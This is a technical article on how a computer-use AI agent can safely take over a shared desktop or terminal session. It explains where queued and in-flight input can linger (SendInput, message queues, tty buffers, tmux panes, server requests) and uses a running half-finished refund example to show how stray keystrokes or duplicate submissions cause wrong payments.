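# Safe takeover of shared sessions by an AI agent: controller ownership, queued and in-flight input, and verified resumption

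## How an agent comes to share a session with a person or another program

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the interface built for people, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Sometimes it starts on an empty machine, but often it has to continue work that a person or another program has begun, such as a half-completed form or a list that a script has partly processed.

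An interactive session is a running desktop, browser or terminal that keeps state (open windows, half-typed text, logged-in accounts) and accepts input. A controller is any person, script or agent that can send input to the session, so someone sitting at a connected keyboard is a controller even when they aren't typing. In a takeover, one controller replaces another while the session keeps running. This is complicated because some input takes effect only after a delay, and stopping the sender does not cancel input already sent.

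### The loop of looking and acting

The model inside an agent acts on the computer only through a surrounding program, the harness. The harness captures the screen, passes the image to the model, carries out the action the model requests, and then repeats the cycle. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for developers building on Claude, describes the steps for a desktop. The model requests an action, such as a left click at a pair of coordinates, and the developer's application performs it and returns a result. The model then either requests another action or finishes with a text answer. Dispatch is the moment when the harness hands an action to the operating system, browser or terminal.

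A model often requests several actions at once. In Anthropic's example, one model reply contains requests for a click on a search box, some typing and a screenshot. The application has to run these in order and stop at the first failure, because the text goes into whatever the click focused. The whole batch is based on a view of the screen from before any of the actions ran.

OpenAI goes further in its developer guide, recommending that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short program, with loops and conditions, for the harness to run. This saves many exchanges between the model and the harness. In *OpenGCUA*, a report on an open agent system, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tested a configuration built around such programs on eight models. It cut the steps per task by an average of 53.0 percent compared with batches of clicks and keystrokes. A program can also check the state of the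 session as it runs, which a fixed batch cannot do, but only if the model included that check.

The model cannot tell from any of this whether an action worked. Under Anthropic's scheme, the application can answer a click with just "OK". In OpenAI's, the status "completed" on a call means that the model has finished generating the request, which the application still has to execute. Even after the application sends a click, the receiving software may ignore it or may not have processed it yet. Zhou and colleagues' harness therefore does not count delivery of an action as evidence of its effect. An agent that takes over from another controller has the same uncertainty about actions it never requested and may have no record of.

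The loop is the same in a browser, but the harness can often also fetch the page's text and a list of its controls, then act on the "Name" box directly instead of on a point on the screen. OpenAI's guide includes a small visitor-badge form that works this way. In a terminal, the screen is a grid of text, and input travels through a pseudo-terminal, the channel that carries characters between the terminal window and the program running in it. Warp's *Full Terminal Use* describes an agent built into the Warp terminal application that reads the same text and writes to the same channel as the person. The person can open a database shell, work in it for a while, and then bring in the agent with a keyboard shortcut.

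Every action has a target, which is the window, tab, pane or element that its sender means to act on. Ordinary typing on a desktop does not specify its target. The system sends keystrokes to whichever window or field currently has focus, and any controller can move the focus. If a person presses Tab after the agent clicks on a field but before the agent types, the agent's text goes into the next field.

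### Reserved, in turn, or at once

The simplest arrangement reserves the session for the agent, so changes on the screen come only from the agent's actions or from the software itself. Anthropic advises developers to use a dedicated virtual machine or container, mainly for security, and its reference implementation runs a Linux desktop on a virtual display inside a container. That container also opens ports through which a person can watch the desktop and interact with it, so the session is reserved only as long as nobody uses those ports.

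Other sessions have several controllers who take turns. In Warp, a Takeover control stops the agent from typing but keeps the shell open, so the person can type into the same running program. A second click hands control back, and the agent resumes from the terminal's current state. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes something similar for a whole Mac desktop. A lock limits use of the computer to one Claude session at a time, other apps are hidden while Claude works, and pressing Esc anywhere stops the agent and returns control to the person.

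This kind of turn-taking can restrict some participants and not others. The lock keeps out a second Claude session but does not restrict the person, whose keyboard has to stay live at least for Esc to work.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the environment or of steps in the work. They noted that both depend on how the system handles actions that are in progress or have just finished, and that someone has to design the rollback. They left open whether the system should abort at once or finish the current step. They considered a person taking over from an agent, but the same problem arises when the agent takes over.

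In the remaining arrangement, several controllers work at once. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* announced that Codex, the company's coding agent, could click and type with its own cursor, and that several agents could run on one Mac without interfering with the user's work in other apps. That claim does not cover work in the same app. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the instructions for the same feature, tells people who want to keep browsing while Codex works to have it use a different browser. Simultaneous work is tolerable here mostly because the controllers stay out of each other's windows.

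How an agent shares a session depends on the setup and can change during a task. According to jxnl.co's *Three ways Codex can use a computer* (2026), Codex works in the background on a Mac but takes over the active desktop on Windows. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says that on recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows and generally waits if the person is typing. When a task first needs the full screen, Claude asks permission and takes over. A person who has been working alongside it is then supposed to stop using the computer.

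### From test machines to people's own computers

An engineer can still avoid most of the problems of sharing a session by giving the agent its own machine, but recent products let agents work on computers that people are using. On October 1, GitHub (2026) added computer use to its Copilot agent on macOS and Windows as a public preview, and demonstrated Copilot working through an expense report in Safari. Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac on November 19. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presented the feature as help with repetitive tasks. The next day, *Google Gemini can now control your Mac while you keep working* (Pandey, 2026) emphasized in its headline that the user can keep working on the same computer.

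GitHub says the feature is meant to reach older software that has no programming interface. Takeover is awkward in such software because the agent may have only the screen to check whether a form went through.

Tests of these agents have mostly assumed the reserved arrangement. Zhou and colleagues point out that controlled evaluations provide a prepared starting state, an initial instruction and an environment set aside for the agent. A user's computer does not reliably provide any of these. The user may keep working, so the agent cannot assume that it alone controls the pointer, keyboard or focused window, or that it caused every change on the screen. Windows open, close and cover one another while the model is still reasoning, so a coordinate that was right when the harness captured it may be wrong by the time the harness dispatches the input. The session may also contain things left from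 earlier use, such as old tabs, similarly named files or an account whose login has expired. The user may also change the request partway through.

One of their cases shows how easily an agent can lose its target. Two models were researching products on Amazon, but the Amazon page was not in the foreground. GPT-6 Astra asked for an image of the browser page it had selected. Qwen3.8-Max asked for a picture of the whole desktop and got a login page for Taobao, a different shop, which was in the foreground. It then had to bring Amazon forward and look again. This caused no harm, but an agent that typed without looking first would have typed into the Taobao page.

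Their evidence for the gap is still thin on the point that matters most for takeover, because they did not count how often a person's keystrokes collided with the agent's. They ran seven model configurations on four macOS tasks, including filling in a visa form and comparing hotels, and tabulated completion and cost. GPT-6 Astra finished all four tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max finished three each. The claim that agents must allow for shared control seems right, but it is an engineering judgement by people who built a harness for real machines, and they give no failure rate to support it.

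### Whom the agent takes over from

How much an agent can find out before it acts depends a good deal on who was there before it.

When an agent shares a session with a person, it can ask whether they pressed the button, which of two open orders they meant, or whether they could leave the keyboard alone for a minute. OpenGCUA's harness has a function for such requests, and for getting help with logins and permission for consequential actions. But the answers are reliable only if the person has been paying attention. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for people who do other work while an agent runs. Among other things, it helps them follow the agent's progress and pick up the context again. People who need that help will not always know what state a form is in. An agent also should not treat a lack of objection as approval, because in *When to Hand Off, When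 to Work Together* (2026), four participants who were busy with their own work found correcting the agent burdensome.

An answer can also arrive late. When Warp's agent is controlling a long-running command that it started, the person's messages wait by default until the command finishes, although the person can use the Takeover control instead of waiting. A person who has agreed to stop can also start again at any time, often out of habit.

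A script cannot answer questions, but the operating system may be able to list its process and stop it. The script may also have a log, and source code that shows what it was going to do next. These are often better evidence than a person's memory of what was meant to happen, but they are weaker evidence of what did happen, because a log entry reading "typed amount" records what the script sent and not what the form received. If the script runs on another machine and reaches the session through a remote connection, the agent may see only keystrokes and no process.

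Another agent that is still running falls between the two cases. Its harness can stop it and report which actions it dispatched and which remain in the current batch. The model can also describe what it was doing, but the harness's record deserves more weight.

A crashed agent can't respond, and it has no running process to stop. Anthropic handles part of this case. If a Claude session crashes while it holds the computer, the lock is released once the software detects that the process is no longer running, so the next agent can take over. That agent still can't tell from the lock's release whether the crashed agent's last click reached the application. The model's conversation, if it survives, may not help much. According to OpenAI's guide, the conversation and the environment have separate state, and continuing one does not restore the other.

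### A half-finished refund

The example used throughout is a shop whose support desk issues refunds through a browser form on an office computer. The form has fields for the order number, the amount in whole dollars, and the reason, and a button marked "Issue refund". A script works through a list of approved refunds by sending simulated keystrokes to the desktop. On order 7315, which is due a $48 refund, the script stalls with the order number filled in and only a 4 in the amount field. The support desk's manager tells an agent to finish the job. Meanwhile, the clerk who normally handles refunds is sitting at the same computer and can also type on it.

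Suppose the agent simply starts. It takes a screenshot, finds the 4, and requests a batch of actions: click the amount field, select its contents, type 48, and click "Issue refund". But the script had already sent its 8 before it stalled, and that 8 arrives just after the agent's 48. The field now reads 488, and the final click sends the customer $488. The harness reports that every action in the batch succeeded.

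The clerk can cause a wrong refund even if none of their keystrokes arrive late. If the clerk presses Tab just before the agent types, the 48 goes into the reason field and the customer gets $4. If the clerk noticed the stall earlier and issued the refund from another computer, the agent will refund the customer a second time, even if it completes the form correctly.

Before acting, the agent needs to establish three things. The first is who owns the session. Three controllers can type into this form, so some authority has to give one of them the exclusive right to do so. The second is whether the old input has ended. Killing the script doesn't guarantee this, because the script had already sent the 8. The third is what the form now contains and whether order 7315 has already been refunded. A screenshot may show only the form's contents.

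The order of the questions also matters. If the agent takes its screenshot before the old input has ended, the stray 8 can make the screenshot out of date a moment later. If the agent waits for the old input to end while the script or the clerk can still send more, it can't know when to stop waiting.

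## Where input can still be waiting after its sender has stopped

In the refund example, the script had sent its 8 before it stalled, but the amount field showed only a 4. The 8 was somewhere between the script and the field. Whether anyone could find or cancel it depends on how far it had got.

This section uses two examples to trace the route that input takes. The first is a click on "Issue refund" that a model requests and a harness carries out on a Windows computer. The second is a line typed in a terminal. Suppose the shop also has a refund command, so that typing "refund 7315 48" and pressing Enter sends the customer $48.

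### Planned, queued and in-flight input

Planned input consists of actions that a controller has decided on but not yet sent. If the controller stops, these actions never happen unless another program can carry them out.

Queued input is input that a controller has sent but the application has not yet read. It can reach the application even after the controller has stopped, although another program can sometimes remove it from the queue first.

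In-flight input is input that the application has read but whose effects are not yet complete or visible. No one can remove this input from a queue anymore, but someone can wait for its effects or use the application's cancel function, if it has one.

The table follows the input from the model to the server. Its desktop rows describe Windows, and other systems differ in the details.

| Stage | Who holds the input | Who can inspect it | Who can cancel it | What comes back to the sender |
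|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply (planned) | The model's provider, then the harness | The harness | The harness, by not running it | Notice that the model has finished generating |
| Harness's list or script (planned) | The harness or the process running the script | The harness, though a script's next action may depend on what it finds | The harness, between actions or by killing the script's process | A result for each action, or the script's output |
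| Driver (planned until dispatch) | The automation library | The program using the library | The same program, until dispatch | The number of events the system accepted |
| System's input stream (queued) | Windows | Low-level hooks, one event at a time | A low-level hook | Nothing more |
| Application's event queue (queued) | Windows, on behalf of one application thread | That thread | The application, by discarding the event | Nothing more |
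| Terminal's input queue (queued) | The operating system's kernel | A program that reads the terminal, which removes the text | A program that can flush the terminal | Often an echo of the text |
| Application's handler (in flight) | The application | The application | The application, if it supports this | Whatever appears on the screen |
| Remote server (in flight) | The server | The server, and anyone it gives a status page | The server, if the work has not gone too far | A reply, or nothing |

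### The model's reply and the harness's list

A click begins as a few lines of text that name an action and a pair of coordinates. In the structured form of OpenAI's computer tool, a call contains an ordered list of such actions. The status "completed" on a call means only that the model finished generating it, so a "completed" click on "Issue refund" in a log shows only that the model planned the click.

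"Completed" can mean other things elsewhere in OpenAI's software. According to *Codex App Server*, the documentation for programs that connect to Codex, an "item/completed" event ends the handling of each proposed file change, and the status inside that event can be "completed", "failed" or "declined". An agent that reads another agent's log therefore has to check what each "completed" refers to.

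Anthropic's computer tool puts each action in its own block, and the harness has to return one result for every block. When a failure stops the batch, the harness returns an error description for the failed action and a fixed reply for each later one: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." A successor can use these results to tell which actions the harness ran, which one failed, and which never left the harness. However, a successful result for a click means only that the harness's attempt to click raised no error, and the click may still have hit the wrong button.

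A batch of five actions on the refund form might be to click the amount field, select its contents, type 48, click "Issue refund", and take a screenshot. If the clerk takes control after the third action, the last two are still planned, and the harness can drop them. The first three may be anywhere between the system's input stream and the finished form, and their "OK" results don't show where they are.

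Anthropic's rule about failures would not stop this batch, because nothing has failed. The harness needs to check before each action whether its model still has control. Anthropic already recommends that applications that ask a person to confirm consequential actions do so before each block, since one batch can complete a multistep action. The harness can check ownership at the same point.

The harness also has to report dropped actions to the model. Anthropic's interface rejects the next request if any tool-use block lacks a result, so the harness must return results for the last two actions even though it dropped them. It could return an error for the refund click, explaining that control had changed hands, and the fixed reply for the screenshot. If it returned "OK" for the click to keep the conversation going, the model would have good reason to treat the refund as issued.

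A batch can be unfinished even when the screen isn't changing. One of Anthropic's actions is a wait of up to 300 seconds, so a click on "Issue refund" queued behind it could stay in the harness's list for five minutes. A single typing action can also be only partly sent. If a harness sends the digits of 48 one at a time and stops after the first, the 4 is already on its way and the 8 is still in the harness.

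### Programs that outlive the model's turn

With a fixed batch, a harness can list exactly which actions remain. This is harder with the generated scripts that OpenAI recommends. The harness can display the code, but whether the script clicks "Issue refund" may depend on what it finds on the page. To stop the script partway through, the harness has to interrupt the process running it.

OpenAI leaves much of this to the developer. In its guide, OpenAI asks for execution limits and support for cancellation, but the service that runs the scripts is part of the developer's application. In its browser example, OpenAI tells the model to use "await", the JavaScript instruction to wait for an operation to finish. A script that doesn't wait for a browser operation it started can return its output while the operation is still running.

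Cancelling the model's turn may also leave a program running. *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, a change to the Codex software, revised the documentation on interruptions. In the earlier text, the server would ask to cancel running subprocesses. In the revised text, it asks to cancel the active turn and leaves background terminals running until a separate cleanup request stops them. The turn ends with the status "interrupted" in both versions. Notes in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, describe the same behavior when a person presses Ctrl+C or Esc.

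Leaving background terminals running when the model stops makes sense for a programmer who wants to redirect the agent without shutting down a test server. But suppose a background terminal is running a script that types refunds. Stopping the model doesn't stop the script, so it types the next amount even though the model's turn is over and its final status looks reassuring. For the purposes of a takeover, the script is a separate controller with its own planned input.

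### From the driver into the system's input stream

The driver is the automation library that turns a requested click into calls to the browser or operating system. OpenAI's examples use Playwright for browsers and PyAutoGUI for desktops. Some drivers hold an action before sending it. Playwright, for example, normally waits for a button to be visible and enabled before clicking it. If "Issue refund" is greyed out because a required field is empty, the harness may already have started a click that the browser has not received. That click may go ahead as soon as someone fills in the field.

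On Windows, a program can simulate keyboard and mouse input with the SendInput function. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* defines the return value as the number of events inserted into the input stream. A click consists of two events, a press and a release, so the function returns 2 once both are inserted, whether there is no button at that point, the browser has frozen, or the refund goes through.

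A lower number means that Windows did not accept all the input. The cause may be Windows' restriction on injecting input into applications with higher privileges, but neither SendInput's return value nor its error code identifies this.

Windows puts no other keyboard or mouse input between the events from a single SendInput call, but other input can come between separate calls. If a script sends the 4 in one call and the 8 in another, the clerk can press Tab in between.

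To leave half a second between input events, a program has to send them in separate calls and wait half a second between calls. Microsoft's *When you synthesize input with SendInput, you are also synthesizing the timestamp* (2012) describes a customer who tried to slow down a simulated drag by giving its events different timestamps. All the events still took effect immediately, because the timestamp is only a label and changing it doesn't delay or reorder events.

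During such a pause, the sending program still holds the remaining events. If someone kills that program after the mouse press, it never sends the release and the button stays down. The labels are also poor evidence of who typed first, since a sender can set them to any time.

An input event can still be waiting in a queue after Windows has accepted it. In Microsoft's *When something gets added to a queue, it takes time* (2014), a customer simulated pressing the A key with the SendInput function and immediately checked whether the key was down. Sometimes Windows had not yet recorded it as down. SendInput had put the event in the same queue that physical keyboards use. A system thread takes each event from this queue and passes it to any low-level hooks, which are functions that programs install to monitor or reject input. Windows records the key as down only after every hook has accepted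 the event. Windows also has to choose which application will receive the event.

The thread usually works quickly, but a slow hook can delay an event after SendInput has returned. By then the script would have logged the 8 as sent, and its process might already have exited. A hook is also one of the few places on this route where a program other than the receiving application can block an individual event.

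### The application's queue and its handler

Windows next works out which window should receive the event and adds the event to a queue for the thread that created that window (a thread is a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others). Microsoft's *About Messages and Message Queues* explains that keyboard and mouse messages normally leave this queue in the order they entered it. Queued input becomes in-flight input when the application removes the message from the queue, and the system then calls the window's handler to deal with it.

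Another program has little chance of seeing what is waiting. Microsoft's *Window Messages* describes the queue as hidden even from the application itself, which can take messages only through system functions. One of these functions reports which types of message are present, but according to Microsoft's *GetQueueStatus function (winuser.h)*, it covers only the calling thread's queue, and the result is only a hint about whether the application should look for a message. A harness running as a separate program can't use it to find the script's 8 in the browser's queue.

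WaitForInputIdle checks only whether a process has ever become idle after starting, as Microsoft's *WaitForInputIdle should really be called WaitForProcessStartupComplete* explains. If a browser was idle this morning and is now busy with keystrokes waiting, the function returns immediately, even though its short description suggests that it waits until no input is pending.

The refund amount can still be correct because the browser handles queued input in order. Suppose the 8 is waiting in the browser's queue when the agent selects the contents of the amount field and types 48. The browser handles the 8 first, and the agent's 48 then replaces everything in the field, so the amount is correct. If the agent instead sees the 4 and types only the missing 8, the browser enters both 8s and the field reads 488.

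Retyping the whole amount isn't a complete defense either, because a queue keeps order only among the events that have reached it. If a script on another computer sends keystrokes over a network, its 8 may still be on the way when the agent's 48 reaches the browser. The late 8 can then change the refund to $488, even though the agent cleared the field before typing.

Even on one computer, input can travel by different routes. Some programs imitate typing by posting messages directly to a window. Raymond (2025) explains in *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited* that these messages wait in a different queue from keyboard input. He describes a program that compared the messages with information from a keyboard hook, and the two got out of sync. An agent can't assume that text from such a script and its own keystrokes will arrive in the order the two controllers sent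 them.

A backlog of input can be hard to see on the screen. Windows generally delivers a window's redraw message only when no other messages remain in the queue, so a window with keystrokes waiting may still show its old contents. If the window stops responding for more than several seconds, Windows replaces it with a "ghost window" of the same size and appearance. A screenshot then shows the ghost window, while the application may still have input to process.

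Typed text can be in flight even while it waits in a queue. When a person or program presses a key, a typical Windows application first removes a key-press message from its queue. It then calls a function that translates the key into a character and puts a new message containing that character in the same queue. The character counts as in flight under the definition used here, because the application has begun to process the input and has not finished.

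A handler can also ignore a message, so that the input changes nothing. SendInput does not report this afterward. Another Windows function, SendMessage, calls a handler directly and waits for it to finish. That gives the sender better evidence than a count of inserted events, but it may not cover the whole effect. For example, the handler for a refund button can finish as soon as it has started a request to the shop's server.

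### A line of typing in a terminal

In a terminal, the characters of "refund 7315 48" go through the pseudo-terminal to an input queue in the operating system's kernel, where they stay until a program reads them. GNU's *I/O Queues* also calls this queue the typeahead buffer.

When a program can read typed input depends on the terminal's mode. The Open Group's POSIX standard for Unix-like systems defines a canonical mode in which a program receives nothing until the line is complete. Until then, an erase character deletes the last character of the line and a kill character deletes all of it. Neither affects a line that has already ended, so a kill character can remove "refund 7315 48" only before someone presses Enter.

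In non-canonical mode, programs can read characters without waiting for a complete line, and the kernel does not process erase characters. Text editors usually work this way, as do most modern shells while they display a prompt. An unfinished command at such a prompt has already moved from the kernel's queue to the shell's own memory.

The display does not make it clear whether input is still waiting. A terminal commonly echoes characters as soon as it receives them, so "refund 7315 48" can appear on the screen before any program has read it.

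Suppose the shell is running a sales report that takes ten minutes. The script types the refund command, presses Enter and exits. The agent confirms that the script is gone, finds no refund for order 7315, and issues one through the browser form. When the report finishes, the shell reads the waiting line and sends the customer a second $48.

The command was queued input for those ten minutes, assuming the report did not read from the terminal. The effect of a queued line depends on which program reads it first, so if the report had prompted for input in the meantime, it might have taken "refund 7315 48" as the response.

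According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *tcflush(3p)*, a program can call `tcflush()` to discard input that the terminal has received but no program has read, output that programs have written but the terminal has not transmitted, or both. Discarding input while the shell was busy with its report would remove the refund command. Discarding only output would leave the command in the queue and could remove text that would have helped the agent work out what had happened.

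The tcflush function acts only on the kernel's queues, which GNU's manual distinguishes from the buffers that programs keep for themselves. It cannot discard characters that a program has already read, text that is still on a network connection to the terminal, or keystrokes that a script has yet to send. If the shell has read the command, the refund is in flight and flushing the terminal does not stop it.

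The function returns 0 when it succeeds, as the current Linux documentation, Linux man-pages' *tcflush(3)* (2026), also specifies. It doesn't report how much text it discarded or what the text was. If an agent flushes the terminal just as the sales report ends, the flush may have removed the refund command, or the shell may have read it a moment earlier. The function returns 0 in both cases, so the agent has to check the order to find out whether the refund went through.

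If a background process tries to flush its controlling terminal, the system normally sends its process group a signal that suspends the group by default. The queue does not record who sent each character, so a flush can remove the clerk's typing along with the script's.

The terminal can lose input even if nobody flushes the queue. The queue has a limited size, and under POSIX, what happens when it overflows depends on the system. The system also discards waiting input when the last process closes the terminal. Killing a script that simulated keystrokes doesn't discard the waiting input, because the shell still has the terminal open.

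### A request with no reply

The browser has passed the click on "Issue refund" to its handler and sent a request to the shop's server. The page shows a loading spinner. The request may still be on its way, the server may be working on it, or the server may have issued the refund and its reply may be late or lost. The browser can't distinguish these cases because it has received no reply in any of them.

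The refund is in flight in all of these cases, even the one in which the server has already sent the money, because the effect isn't yet visible in the session. Emptying the browser's queue would do nothing, since the browser has already read the click.

Cancellation can fail even when both sides have agreed on how to do it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, lets a client ask a server to stop work on a request. The protocol accounts for the server finishing before the cancellation arrives, and it allows the server to ignore the cancellation if it cannot cancel the request.

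Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that receives a cancellation should stop and send no response to the original request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. A client that receives no response therefore can't conclude that the server did nothing. If the server had already finished, the client may ignore the response that would have shown this. When money is involved, the harness should at least log late responses, even if the model has moved on.

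The protocol recommends that when a request times out, the client cancel it and stop waiting for the response. This limits the wait but doesn't undo work that the server has already done. An ordinary refund form may not even have an agreed way to cancel a request. Closing the browser tab doesn't guarantee that the shop's server will stop, and it removes the page where the confirmation would have appeared.

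## Why addressing the right window does not show that old input has ended

An agent that can name its target exactly may seem able to ignore whatever is still on its way from someone else. If its harness can send 48 to the amount field of one particular window, it may not seem to matter where the script's 8 has got to. The reasoning goes like this:

1. My next action names the refund window.
2. So the action will reach the refund window.
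3. So nothing else will reach it.
4. So I may proceed.

The first statement may be true, but it concerns only the agent's new input. It doesn't guarantee that the action will arrive, because actions don't always go where they are addressed. Even if the action arrives correctly, other input can still get in. And even an undisturbed form wouldn't make it safe to proceed, because the clerk may already have refunded order 7315 from another computer.

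### What decides where a keystroke goes

A harness may record an action as "type 48 in the amount field" but carry it out with a function that has no parameter for the field, such as Windows' SendInput. In *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), Microsoft's Raymond Chen explains that SendInput works at the bottom of the input system, through the same mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use. It has no information about what will happen to the input. Much higher levels of the system choose the window, for example by checking what lies under the pointer.

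Windows chooses the receiving window after dispatch, when it takes the event out of the system queue. For a keystroke, the choice depends on the focus, which Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* calls a temporary property of a window. The "amount field" entry in the harness's record is therefore a prediction about where the focus will be when Windows processes the event.

A screenshot may not show which window will receive typed input either. Microsoft (2013) describes a program that starts so slowly that the user has switched to Calculator by the time the program's window opens. Windows keeps that window in the background, but a caret blinks in its text box and the program has received a message that it is active. An agent that took the blinking caret as proof of focus would type into Calculator.

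Some drivers can address a window directly, but not on every system. Cua is a company that makes an open-source driver for computer-use agents. It says that on Wayland, a display system for Linux, knowing where a window is does not change which window receives input. Its driver will not send raw background keystrokes on Wayland, to avoid typing into the wrong application.

An action can also reach the right program and still do nothing. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) describes sending simulated clicks directly to Chrome's process on a Mac. The clicks arrived, but the part of the browser that runs the page discarded them without an error because they lacked details that a real mouse click carries.

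### Keystrokes in the wrong terminal pane

The same problem occurs in terminals. The program tmux divides one terminal into several panes, each with its own shell, and its send-keys command types text into them from outside. Shipwright's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a tool that runs teams of coding agents in tmux, reports that when Claude Code opens four or more agent panes at once, keystrokes can go to the wrong pane. Some panes then stay empty while others receive duplicate or garbled commands.

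Shipwright attributes this to tmux handling pane splits and typing asynchronously. It recommends giving each agent a separate window, or waiting a tenth of a second between creating a pane and typing into it. The wait makes a collision less likely but can't rule one out, since another agent can split the window in the meantime.

Shipwright's sample command points to a more specific cause. It names the session but no pane, so tmux sends the keys to the active pane. A new pane normally becomes active as soon as tmux creates it. If several agents start together, the pane that was active when one of them planned its command may no longer be active when tmux sends it. *tmux-msg*, a script for sending messages to panes, describes the same behavior for a window with several panes, where only the active one receives the keys.

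This troubleshooting entry gives no failure count, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but other developers give similar advice. In *tmux Control Patterns*, eins78 calls targeting the main source of bugs in controlling tmux from a program, and recommends addressing each pane by its unique identifier and not typing into newly created panes at all.

### Old input that reaches the same window

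A unique identifier gets the agent's text into the right pane, but the pane may already contain unsubmitted text from another sender. According to *tmux-msg*, submitting a command takes two calls to send-keys, one for the text and one for Enter, and a program that forgets the second leaves the text unsubmitted. Suppose the script typed "refund 7315 48" and stopped before it sent Enter. The agent addresses that pane and presses Enter to see whether the shell responds. The shell runs the waiting command and refunds the customer $48. The agent may then send the same refund again through the browser form.

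On a Windows desktop, an action sent to the right window can overtake older input still waiting in the browser's queue. Cua's driver delivers background input by posting messages to the target window, and keyboard input waits separately from these messages. Microsoft's *The posted message queue vs the input queue vs the message queue* (2013) explains that posted messages are handled first. If the browser is busy, the agent's 48 can therefore go ahead of an 8 that the script sent earlier, and the field then reads 488. This example is inferred from how the queues work; neither Microsoft nor Cua reports a case of it.

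Other old keystrokes were meant for a different window. Suppose the script also keeps a tally in a spreadsheet on the same desktop, and its last keystroke for the tally, an 8, is delayed by a slow network connection. Before it arrives, the agent brings the refund form to the front, clicks the amount field and types 48. Windows then sends the late 8 to that field because it now has the focus, and the amount becomes 488. If the agent had left the spreadsheet in front, the 8 would have gone to the tally, so the takeover itself caused the error.

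A key that is still held down can change what the agent's keystrokes do. Microsoft warns that SendInput does not reset the keyboard, so keys already down can interfere with the new events, and advises programs to check for them first. If the script pressed Ctrl for a shortcut and stopped before releasing it, the agent's 4 and 8 become Ctrl+4 and Ctrl+8, which switch to the fourth and eighth tabs in the common Windows browsers. The keystrokes reach the right window, but the amount stays at 4, and the agent's next click lands on whatever is at that point in another tab.

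Blocking keyboard input does not release a key that is already held down. The Windows function BlockInput keeps keyboard and mouse events from reaching applications, but according to Microsoft, it does not change the table in which Windows records which keys are down.

A program can also keep writing to the refund form after the agent has taken over, without using the keyboard or the focus. In the software that Zhou and colleagues built, a program acts through handles, references to a particular device, application, window or tab. Each handle keeps its own target, so selecting a new window does not redirect the other handles. This suits an agent that works in several windows, because its spreadsheet commands can't end up in the browser when someone switches windows.

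A new agent's choice of window has no effect on an old program's handles. If the previous agent left a program running with a handle to the refund form, that program can still fill in the amount and press the button. Resetting or rebinding the target invalidates the references tied to it, but selecting the window does not. Unless it resets or rebinds the target, the system needs a way to recognize and refuse an earlier owner's actions, such as a generation number that increases with each change of owner.

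### A wrong refund with every action on target

Suppose the script runs on another computer and types through a remote-desktop connection. To finish the refund, the agent's harness runs a short program that uses the accessibility interface, the description of windows and controls that an operating system provides for screen readers and similar tools. The program acts on the amount field and the button directly, without the pointer or keyboard. The times below are illustrative and count from the program's first step.

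| Time (milliseconds) | What happens | Amount field |
|---|---|---|
| −40,000 | The script sends a 4 and an 8. The connection freezes after the 4 gets through. | 4 |
| −5,000 | The manager kills the script. The remote-desktop software still holds the 8. | 4 |
| 0 | The agent's program finds the amount field in the refund window and reads it. | 4 |
| 20 | The program sets the field to 48. | 48 |
| 45 | The program reads the field again and finds 48. | 48 |
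| 60 | The connection recovers, and the 8 enters Windows' input stream. | 48 |
| 65 | The refund form has the focus, so the browser adds the 8 after the 48. | 488 |
| 80 | The program presses "Issue refund". | 488 |
| 95 | The browser sends a request to refund $488. | 488 |

Every action reached the control it named. The program also checked the amount, which was 48 at the time. Cua's driver reports an effect as confirmed only after reading it back through the accessibility interface, and it could have confirmed this one. Another check at 75 milliseconds would have caught the 8, but not an 8 that arrived at 78. Old input can still arrive between the program's last check and the click, however short that gap is.

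SendInput can close that gap, since Windows lets no other keyboard or mouse input in between the events of a single call. If pressing Enter submits the form, the agent can send Ctrl+A to select the contents of the amount field, then 4, 8 and Enter, all in one call. A late 8 then arrives either before the sequence, in which case the 48 replaces it, or after the Enter. For a form this simple, that is an improvement on typing and clicking separately.

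If the agent sends its input in one uninterrupted call, it cannot read the amount before submitting. The call also guarantees only the order in which events enter the keyboard and mouse stream. If the clerk presses Tab just before the call, the whole sequence goes into the reason field, and the Enter sends the customer $4. A Ctrl key that was already down still changes the effect of the digits. Another agent can still alter the amount through the accessibility interface, which bypasses that stream. A late 8 that misses this refund may land in the next one if the form for the next order has opened by then.

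### Input that avoids the shared pointer and keyboard

A developer of background agents could fairly reply that most of these accidents come from sharing a single pointer, keyboard and focus, and that an agent can now work without them.

On a Mac, the ordinary way to simulate a click puts it into the same stream as the physical mouse's input, so the pointer jumps to that spot. Bonacci, who built Cua's driver for the Mac, tried bringing the target app to the front first, which worked but took the focus away from the user. The driver now sends clicks to a single process through SkyLight, a private Apple framework, and makes the app behave as if it were active without raising its window. Keystrokes are simpler because macOS lets a program send them to one process, where they enter only that app's event queue.

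The background modes of Claude and Codex on the Mac work similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user unless the user chooses "Full control", which makes it take over the screen. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* reports that Codex's separate cursors don't bring apps to the front. Zhou and colleagues note that the companies have not published key details of how their systems work. Bonacci had to reverse-engineer macOS to build a similar tool.

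Zhou and colleagues' own harness, which uses Cua's driver on the Mac, first tries to act on a control through the accessibility interface, the method that disturbs the user least. If that isn't possible or doesn't work, it sends input to a point within the target window, in the background where the app and the system allow it. As a last resort, it uses ordinary foreground input, which it has to coordinate with the user.

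This solves part of the problem. An agent that works this way doesn't need to bring the refund form to the front, so it doesn't divert the script's 8 from the spreadsheet. An accessibility action that presses a button also doesn't normally depend on whether someone is holding Ctrl.

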